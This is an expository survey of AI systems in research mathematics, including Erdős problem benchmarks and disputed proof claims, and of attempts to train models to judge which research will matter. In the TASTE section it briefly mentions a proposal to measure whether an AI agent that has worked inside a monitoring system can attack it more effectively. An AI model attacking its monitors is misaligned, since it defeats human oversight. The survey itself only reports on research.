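AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps this loop but lets the model edit whole programs of several hundred lines. Its best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve found its method indirectly, by improving a program that searches numerically for such methods. The language model therefore rewrote a search procedure, which AlphaZero could not do, but people still chose what the search should minimise.

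AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and it benefited from stronger language models, which FunSearch did not. A generator that makes better proposals needs fewer of them. The loop also gives some support to the context thesis. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, and its proposals improve because it reads better programs. When Novikov and colleagues kept showing the model the original program instead of the evolved ones, the results were clearly worse. But an outside test selects the programs the model reads, and the model retains nothing after the run.

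Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, observes that systems of this kind work best when the objective is a number that a computer can calculate. For most theorems, no such number measures progress on a half-finished proof, so whoever is looking for the proof has to judge whether the current approach is worth continuing.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some famous and others neglected. Many of the first ones that AI systems solved were obscure and could be solved with standard techniques. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website cataloguing the problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered the most difficult and interesting. A person who settled any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal.

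Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the research group Epoch AI tested five models on a set of mathematical conjectures. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

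Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many of them with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Question | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can *n* whole numbers be if no two subsets have the same sum? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if every finite part is very nearly two-colourable? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
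| 126 | How few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every rational growth rate from 1 up to 2 belong to some two-colourable graph? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest, since Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling like this makes the largest of *n* numbers 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction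 of 2ⁿ.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much raised the number of solutions from two to five. All 172 completed attempts on another 56 problems failed, with two to five attempts per problem. Waiting a few weeks for a different model produced more solutions. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them through a single release from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the set.

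The requirement to write everything in Lean probably makes these scores too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library did not yet contain a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

The models could also consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, access to the same collection had made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because the models had already learned what they needed in training. The result is still a small piece of evidence against expecting much from reading alone.

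Arranging the context well may matter more. Liu describes Pharos, a system that runs a group of AI agents like a research team, with a shared board of possible routes to a proof. Astra on its own had failed, even with expert guidance, to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry called the Hartshorne conjecture. Inside Pharos, with the same weights, it found one in 20 hours without help. However, Liu chose this success to illustrate his own group's work, and he gives no failure rate.

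### Results by the hundred

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The claims include the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of prime numbers. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

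OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published family. That fraction is not quite a success rate, because OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish and, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes, released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating that claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

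Checking the proofs has been slower than producing them. At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Liu reports that OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OSVerify is a checking agent in which one model proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. These findings do not show that the eleven theorems are false, because many mistakes in a long paper can be repaired.

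Lean code removes most doubt about the logic, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Even correct Lean code can cause confusion, as it did with OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid but different solution. Liu adds that the proof covers equations with an external force, so it does not settle the version that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

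OpenAI made larger claims on 26 October. It announced a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object, but the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it.

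On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without the external force. Liu wrote that month that nobody had independently checked the Navier–Stokes proof and that its numerical part had not been released. Both claims are too recent to count as established. The main evidence comes from earlier results that outsiders have confirmed, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 in July. The counterexample is an explicit formula, and other researchers verified it by computer within a day.

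### Gowers's trial and Tao's doubts

In May 2026, the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers ran a less formal test, giving GPT-5.5 Pro open problems in number theory and no help. Within an hour, the model had replaced a known exponential bound with a polynomial one, according to *Gowers + ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, a summary by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026). Polynomials grow much more slowly than exponentials. At *n* = 50, for example, *n*³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about a million billion. An MIT mathematician who had worked on the problem called the key idea "completely original".

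This is one run by one user, and an expert can call an idea original only because he has not seen the paper it came from. But the trial tests the model's own judgement, which FunSearch could not, because the model had to choose an approach and pursue it without a program scoring its partial attempts. Gowers has since had the same experience with two more problems. He recounts in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Pro solved both at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on them, which he found "not particularly pleasant".

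A year earlier, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had identified judgement as what AI lacked. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, from June 2025, he said that AI had trouble detecting when it had taken a wrong turn. He said AlphaZero had developed a "sense of smell" for Go and chess positions, and he wanted the same for proof strategies, in effect a value function for unfinished proofs. A system could then assess whether splitting a problem in two had left two easier problems that were probably true.

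Later that year, in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason*, he said that "AI really struggles" outside the literature and its training data, and that what sounds like reasoning is really a guess at the next sentence. Yet by December, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he expected systems to work through thousands of conjectures within a few years and solve some prominent ones. OpenAI solved a prominent one ten months later.

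In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao sets aside the question of whether models now have a mathematical "sense of smell". He asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a fair share of research-level mathematics, then asks what mathematicians want from it. He argues that solving problems used to be a workable proxy for understanding and is ceasing to be one. He also cites a controlled test from the First Proof project, which posed ten problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one AI solution to each of seven problems.

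He went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes him as saying that blindly optimising for solved problems is now "actively harmful" to mathematics. So his main complaint is now about what the models are used for rather than what they can't do. His earlier diagnosis looks out of date for many problems, since it's hard to see how a model could solve them in a few hours without some ability to pick promising routes. Errors like those OSVerify found suggest that this ability is still uneven.

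### Are good ideas too rare to find?

Ventura and Brown raise a more general objection in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, arguing that valuable things are so rare among possible things that no direct search could find them. If *B* is the set of all candidates and *G* the set of good ones, the chance that a random candidate is good is the density *d* = |*G*| / |*B*|.

Three-letter English words are common enough to find easily by random sampling. Of the 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter strings, 1,340 are in the Scrabble dictionary, so the density *d* is 7.6%. Thirty random strings will include at least one word about nine times in ten.

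For books, Ventura and Brown use the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel*, which holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. They ask only for a book made entirely of real words, in any order, and treat every word as having five letters. About one five-letter string in a thousand is a word, so a sentence of 20 words has a density of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and a book of 10,933 such sentences has a density of about 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a trillion trillion books a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 10¹²² books and would still have almost no chance of having found one.

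The arithmetic is right for a searcher who treats all candidates alike. For a trained generator, the expected number of tries is 1 / *q*(*G*), where *q*(*G*) is the probability that one of its samples is good. This probability equals the density only if the generator picks uniformly at random. The book above has 218,660 words. If a generator produces a real word 999,999 times in a million, the chance that the whole book consists of real words is 0.999999²¹⁸⁶⁶⁰, or about 80%. The search then usually succeeds on the first try, although the library and the set of good books are unchanged.

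Search also takes far fewer attempts when partial results can be checked. Someone who types random five-letter strings, and learns only at the end whether all 20 words of a sentence are real, needs about 10⁶⁰ attempts on average. If they can check each word before moving on to the next, they need only about 20,000 strings in total. FunSearch's scores provide this kind of intermediate check for programs, and lemmas provide it for proofs.

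Ventura and Brown acknowledge that language models write coherent English, but they expect language modelling to be "a creative dead-end" because training teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of existing text. This is a better argument than the one about density, because it concerns where the generator puts its probability. The training data is full of real words but contains no proofs of unproved theorems, so a model could be excellent at producing words and still have a *q*(*G*) of practically zero for those proofs.

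Epoch's repeated attempts give rough measurements of *q*(*G*) for open problems, if a whole attempt counts as one sample. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 548 in one of three. It failed all 172 attempts at the 56 problems it never solved, so its average success rate on them is unlikely to be much above 2%. Some valuable results that no person had found were thus well within the model's reach, while others may have been beyond it. Adamczewski and Bloom also think, after a first look, that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four solutions to problem 126.

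Ventura and Brown propose searching for programs instead of finished works, and preferring short programs that take a long time to run. By this standard, a million zeros count as trivial because a short program produces them immediately, and a million coin tosses count as random because they need a program about as long as the list of results. A table of perfect moves for every chess position would probably count as interesting, since a few pages of code could compute it from the rules, but would take far longer than the age of the universe to finish.

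There are also far fewer short programs than books in the library, about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits against more than 10¹'⁹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ books. Even 10³⁰ programs are far too many to try one by one. Ventura and Brown acknowledge that no procedure can decide in general whether an object has a shorter program than the known ones, so any real search has to use a rougher evaluator.

FunSearch already follows half of this advice. It searched for a short function that builds a good subset of the eight-dimensional grid, rather than searching through the grid's 2⁶⁵⁶¹ subsets (about 10¹⁹⁷⁵). But it did not look for slow programs, and a language model, the supposed dead end, wrote its candidates. Ventura and Brown have a strong case against searching blindly through finished works, but their alternative is still a search, in a better-chosen space, which is close to what Simon meant by heuristics.

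### Originality and next-token training

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly tested the worry about training. Language models normally learn by *next-token prediction*, predicting each token from the text before it. Nagarajan and colleagues suspected that this makes models short-sighted when an output has to be planned as a whole. One of their examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Its writer had to think of sneakers before choosing shoes and spies.

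Their simplest task, sibling discovery, reduces the riddle to symbols. A hidden graph contains parents, each with several children. Every training example names two children and then their shared parent. From many examples, the model has to work out which children belong to which parent, store this in its weights, and produce new triplets of the same form. The graph never appears in the context because the task also tests recall from a large memory.

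The score is the share of outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another. Suppose a model produces 1,000 triplets, of which 300 are wrong, 400 are copies of training examples and 100 repeat other outputs. The remaining 200 give it a score of 0.2.

The task is hard because the parent comes last, so the model has to choose a parent internally before it writes either child. If the parent came first, the model could name one and then pick two of its children without planning. Next-token training does not teach this planning well, because by the time the model predicts the parent, both children are already in its context and it can infer the parent from them.

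Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with two methods that make the model learn several tokens together. In *teacherless training*, the model predicts the whole output without seeing the correct earlier tokens. *Diffusion models* generate a whole sequence by refining it in stages. Both methods produced more original output. In a language model with two billion weights, teacherless training raised the creativity score and reduced copying on all four tasks the researchers designed.

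They also changed where the randomness comes from. The usual way to get varied output is to pick each token partly at random. In *seed-conditioning*, each training example starts with a meaningless random string, and at test time the model gets a new string and then always picks the most probable token. This worked about as well as the usual method, and sometimes better. They conjecture that the string lets the model settle on one idea at the start instead of weighing many at each token.

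The experiments show that next-token training learns this skill inefficiently, not that it can't learn it, a distinction Nagarajan and colleagues also draw. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model could first write the parent in its notes and then give the triplet in the required order. That wouldn't help with every task, since another requires triangles in a graph, where three connections have to fit together at once and no reordering of the tokens makes this easy. Still, the systems that proved theorems in 2026 worked for hours before answering, and their results are better evidence of what such systems can do than a small model's first guesses.

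### Whether the new proofs contain new concepts

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that *n* points in the plane can have only slightly more than *n* pairs exactly one unit apart. The disproof uses algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, according to Quanta Magazine. Within a week mathematicians had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. In Boden's terms this is a strong example of combinational creativity, because it joined two existing fields and gave people a method they could reuse.

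Astra's solution to problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, needed even less new material. It uses a standard technique, counting the same arrangements of a graph's vertices in two ways and comparing the totals. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". They also warn that a famous problem can be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may take a long time to distinguish such a change from a significant new idea.

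Sometimes a result owes more to earlier work than it first appears. When OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, it said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the broadest search for new concepts. Xie had an AI system read 38 of OpenAI's 372 families, pick out the main devices in each proof and search the literature for precedents. The system graded some devices as new, including the central construction in the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But the most common pattern was an established method applied in a new setting. For example, one manuscript applies a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points to a long-standing question about Thompson's group.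 Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, the framework that made Peter Scholze famous.

These grades are provisional because an AI assigned them, nobody has confirmed the proofs, and "new" means only that the search found no precedent. Creating a foundational theory is also a high standard, since very few mathematicians ever do it. A more modest test of a concept is whether it is useful elsewhere. Xie reports that one lemma from the release leads to a further theorem about circuit size, with the proof to follow in a separate paper.

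*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a harder test proposed by Peter Sarnak of Princeton. He would ask a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne completed the original proof in 1974 with tools from algebraic geometry that others had spent decades developing. To succeed, the prover would have to invent those tools or a substitute. Existing language models can't be tested fairly this way, because their training data includes material about Deligne's proof.

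Definitions determine which questions anyone can ask. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, imagined an AI oracle that could settle any statement but could not make definitions. In his thought experiment, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician immediately asks the oracle a thousand questions, and her remaining work is to decide what to define and what to ask next.

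Most AI mathematics so far has divided the work in much this way. Bloom chose the 68 problems, which Erdős had posed or popularised, and OpenAI selected the 4,000 that it gave its model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) remarks that each of the results it lists began with mathematicians who cared about the question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the number theorist Daniel Litt as saying that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A model that proves a long theorem unaided must find many such statements, so it does pose problems on a small scale, though in pursuit of a goal that someone else has set.

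Choosing the goal can be most of the difficulty. After OpenAI announced that Astra had proved the existence of non-sofic groups, infinite structures that finite ones cannot approximate, people asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable the same question in ordinary chat windows. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that both models proved it too. They could perhaps have done so weeks earlier, but nobody had known the question was worth asking them.

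## Predicting which research will matter

The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence that a model can tell which problems deserve effort, because people chose most of them. A proof checker cannot score that choice. But there is a large record of how researchers received earlier work, including citations and journals' decisions to accept or reject manuscripts, and experts can be paid to rank proposals. A model could learn judgement from these sources if they reflect what was worth doing and not just what was popular.

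### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, which they measure by citations. If *c*ₜ is the number of new citations a paper gets in year *t*, its impact is the sum of the expected values E[*c*ₜ] over all future years. This sum is Pan and colleagues' expected score with citations as the measure and an infinite horizon. A model has good judgement if it can pick the higher-impact paper from a pair.

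In practice, the labels come from the citations collected so far. Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million preprints published through 2024 and paired papers from the same narrow subject and a similar date. This matching was needed because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 100 and 80 citations was excluded, because the lead is only 20% of the larger total. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

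*Scientific Judge* is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and picks the one it predicts will have more citations. The researchers trained several versions by reinforcement learning, most of them built on Alibaba's open Qwen models. The model writes eight answers for each pair, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If two answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. These scores are used to make the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct answers. The model learns nothing from a pair if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong.

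In one example, the judge compared two papers from July 2025, one about a reinforcement learning algorithm and the other about generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, reasoning that methods of generating data change quickly while optimisation algorithms last.

The tests used wider citation gaps than the training. In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. As in Pan and colleagues' test, a judge had to choose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. These are the results for the most accurate version, which has 30 billion weights.

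| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

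The result for 2025 is the most informative, because the training papers stopped at the end of 2024. The underlying Qwen model came out in July 2025, so it might already have contained information about some of the test papers. But training still raised the score from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs from September to December, after the model's release. The citation counts date from July 2026, when even the oldest 2025 papers had been out for less than 19 months. The evidence on new papers therefore covers only a year or so of the indefinite future included in the definition of taste.

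To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained a separate version on computer science alone. Its score on physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on every field. Some of what it learned therefore applies to other fields, but much of the ability to judge physics papers has to come from physics. The improvement in biology, a field missing from the training data, was nine more correct pairs out of 160.

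Accuracy rose steadily with more data and with larger models. However, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without any of this training. The trained judge got about eleven more pairs right in 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's training data may also have shown which of the older papers became well known. Still, the comparison suggests that training gave a fairly small model a skill that a leading model already had.

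### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train *Scientific Thinker*, which proposes a follow-up to a paper based on its title and abstract. For a paper on whether a popular form of reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do, it suggested rewarding lines of reasoning that looked promising but that the original model would rarely have produced.

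There is no correct answer to compare such a proposal with, so the judge runs a tournament. The Thinker writes eight ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven matches that it wins. An idea that wins five gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71, and training makes ideas like it more likely.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the ideas by majority vote. The trained 30-billion-weight Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from after the training period. Training also raised its average win rate against the three evaluators' own ideas from 30.3% to 54.2%, though it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more than half the time.

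Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so no experiment has tested whether they were good. To support the evaluation, Tong and colleagues report that the same panel of models picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But the Thinker was trained to produce ideas that a language model would vote for, and both that model and the panel judged which paper would have more citations. A panel can be reliable on ordinary papers but unreliable on text optimised for a similar judge, much as KataGo is reliable against ordinary opponents but not against those trained to exploit it.

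When the researchers replaced the trained judge with a model that had learned nothing from citations, the resulting Thinker still won 73.0% of its matches against the untrained version. This suggests that most of the improvement over an even split came from optimising against a language model's opinion, even without training on citations. Training the judge on citations added another 8.5 points.

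### Why TastyBench gave a different answer

In 2025 *TastyBench* seemed to show that models could hardly predict citations. It searched for papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published between January and March 2024, with at least 20 citations. From 200 results it kept the 38 that improved the learning algorithm itself for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked these by *citation velocity*, the slope of the line that best fits a paper's citations over its first 15 months.

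A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the ideas in pairs, and the designers turned each model's choices into an Elo ranking. A model's score was the correlation between its ranking and the true one. The designers tried asking the models which project to pursue, asking which would maximise citation velocity, and asking for a plain prediction about the published papers. All the models did about equally badly with all three prompts. For 25 of the papers, the designers replaced the core idea with a summary of 300 to 400 words, but this helped little. Even with the full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of only 0.525.

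In the bell-curve model from earlier, a judge with a correlation of 0.525 picks the better of two random papers about 68% of the time. When the papers' true values are two standard deviations apart, the same judge is right about 81% of the time. The wide citation gaps in Tong and colleagues' tests could therefore explain much of the difference in accuracy, even if the judgement was equally good. *TastyBench* also set a harder task because it compared fairly successful papers on one narrow topic and hid how the experiments turned out. Scientific Judge reads abstracts, which usually report the main finding, so it is often judging how people will receive a finished result. This is easier than judging whether an experiment is worth running.

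The benchmark's designers concluded that frontier models did not have superhuman research taste, but they declined to call it subhuman because they had no human scores for comparison. The papers in the benchmark all described ideas that had succeeded well enough to be published, so it could not test whether a model recognises an idea that will fail.

### Learning from where papers were published

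Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, judged research by its journal instead of its citations. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without its methods, results, authors or journal. They then fine-tuned small models (trained them further on specialised examples) to predict the tier from the pitch, using about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field. All the test articles appeared after June 2025.

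With four equally common tiers, random guessing scores 25%. The best fine-tuned model in each field scored from 55.0% (public administration) to 85.5% (psychology), while two frontier models that were not fine-tuned averaged about 32%. Training three models in all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, to judge the same 120 pitches.

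| Who judged the management pitches | Individual accuracy | Majority vote, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Editors and board members | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 11 frontier models | 31.1% on average, 38.8% for the best | – |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% | – |

Much of the fine-tuned models' large lead in these figures comes from knowing where the boundaries between tiers fall. Six of the 11 frontier models put no pitches in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The frontier models could still rank pitches quite well without fine-tuning, and when Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches was better, the gap almost closed. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 78.7% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 84.3%, compared with 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before the fine-tuning.

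The fine-tuned models might also have learned to recognise journals from their typical topics and phrases. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't be enough, because models without the fine-tuning score close to chance even though they have probably read about the journal hierarchies. This argument is weak because a model could learn those cues during fine-tuning. Their test with shortened pitches is more useful. When they cut each pitch to a brief statement of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model evidently relied on wording that the short version left out. A test on journals absent from the training data would better show whether the models learned to judge research or to recognise journals.

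Reasoning did not help. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing a tier scored 40.3%, well below the models trained to output a label directly. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with reasoning on than with it off. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so examples convey it better than explanations do. Tong and colleagues successfully trained models to reason about citations, but they used about 160 times as many examples, and their models chose between only two options.

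### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

A third way to get labels is to ask experts directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August, tests whether models can predict which research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. (TasteVal is a different test.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to measure whether an AI agent that has worked inside a monitoring system can attack it more successfully than one that has only read the system's specification.

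Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test whether the scores were reliable, Baig and colleagues compared each pair's scores with the other pair's. Before discussion, the two pairs agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

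Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all the revised judgments was 49%. But among judgments a researcher marked as strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that the conversation contributed to the increase. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals raised agreement further.

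The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that passed both filters, and no proposal appears in more than ten pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that humans agree with its labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and compared the two scores. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals.

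Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and the lowest score was 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the top score on Pan and colleagues' test, scored 48% here. That is surprising if both benchmarks measure one general ability, but an important difference is that the labels here come from opinion, while Pan and colleagues' came from what happened next.

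The gap between people and models is also less certain than it looks, because one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, estimated human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%.

Baig and colleagues also gave models the scoring instructions that the researchers had received, along with the researchers' scores and comments on proposals for 30 other questions. The prompts asked for the preferences of a particular researcher, identified by number.

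| Model | No guidance | Instructions | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The instructions helped all five models, though two gained only a point or two. Adding examples to the instructions raised the scores of two models and lowered those of three. Models with examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a certain researcher seemed to like. This counts against the context thesis, since the models were given detailed judgments on 90 proposals and mostly failed to draw general lessons from them. But more reasoning did help one model, Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

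Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, and they found one error that those models might avoid. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to. On the 18 such pairs, hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points. On the 74 pairs from different questions, where this problem hardly arises, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions visible.

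They also report a small blind trial of AI-written ideas with human judges. A language model wrote 40 ideas, and in December 2025 they entered the two they thought best in a real selection round for a research programme. The selectors did not notice that a model had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74 proposals.

### Fashion and reputation

Papers on fashionable topics or by famous authors attract more citations, and useful datasets and surveys are cited whether or not they contain a new idea. Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the author's network, and that they aren't available when researchers are deciding whether to pursue an idea. They therefore prefer publication records. But their labels have the same problem, because editors follow fashions too and a journal's rank is a form of reputation. Gong and colleagues accept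 that a journal's tier is a proxy for quality.

Tong and colleagues defend citations as a community's verdict by appealing to David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They also ran two controls. In one, both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subject area, which removes most of the effect of a famous name. In the other, the two abstracts were close in meaning, which limits the effect of a fashionable topic. Training improved both Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on both controls, so they had learned more than which names and subjects are popular.

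The evidence from other measures is ambiguous, because a judge of importance and a judge of popularity would both improve on them. The judge became better at predicting conference reviewers' scores, which are closer to an assessment of quality. But that test paired papers from the top and bottom of the range and dropped those on which reviewers disagreed most, so it provides little evidence about close decisions. The judge also became better at predicting online attention, which Tong and colleagues themselves say does not measure scientific quality.

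One reader of *TastyBench* suggested asking models to propose research topics and comparing them with what the field did next. The designers replied that this, too, assumes that actual trends are the best available answer. Any label taken from a field's behaviour has the same weakness, because if everybody works on the wrong problem for a decade, the model that best predicts their work gets the highest score.

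### What expert agreement can show

Expert opinion avoids some of these distortions but is very noisy. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies of peer review in which the average agreement between reviewers was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among their own management experts was 0.05. Neither seniority, confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted which experts would be accurate.

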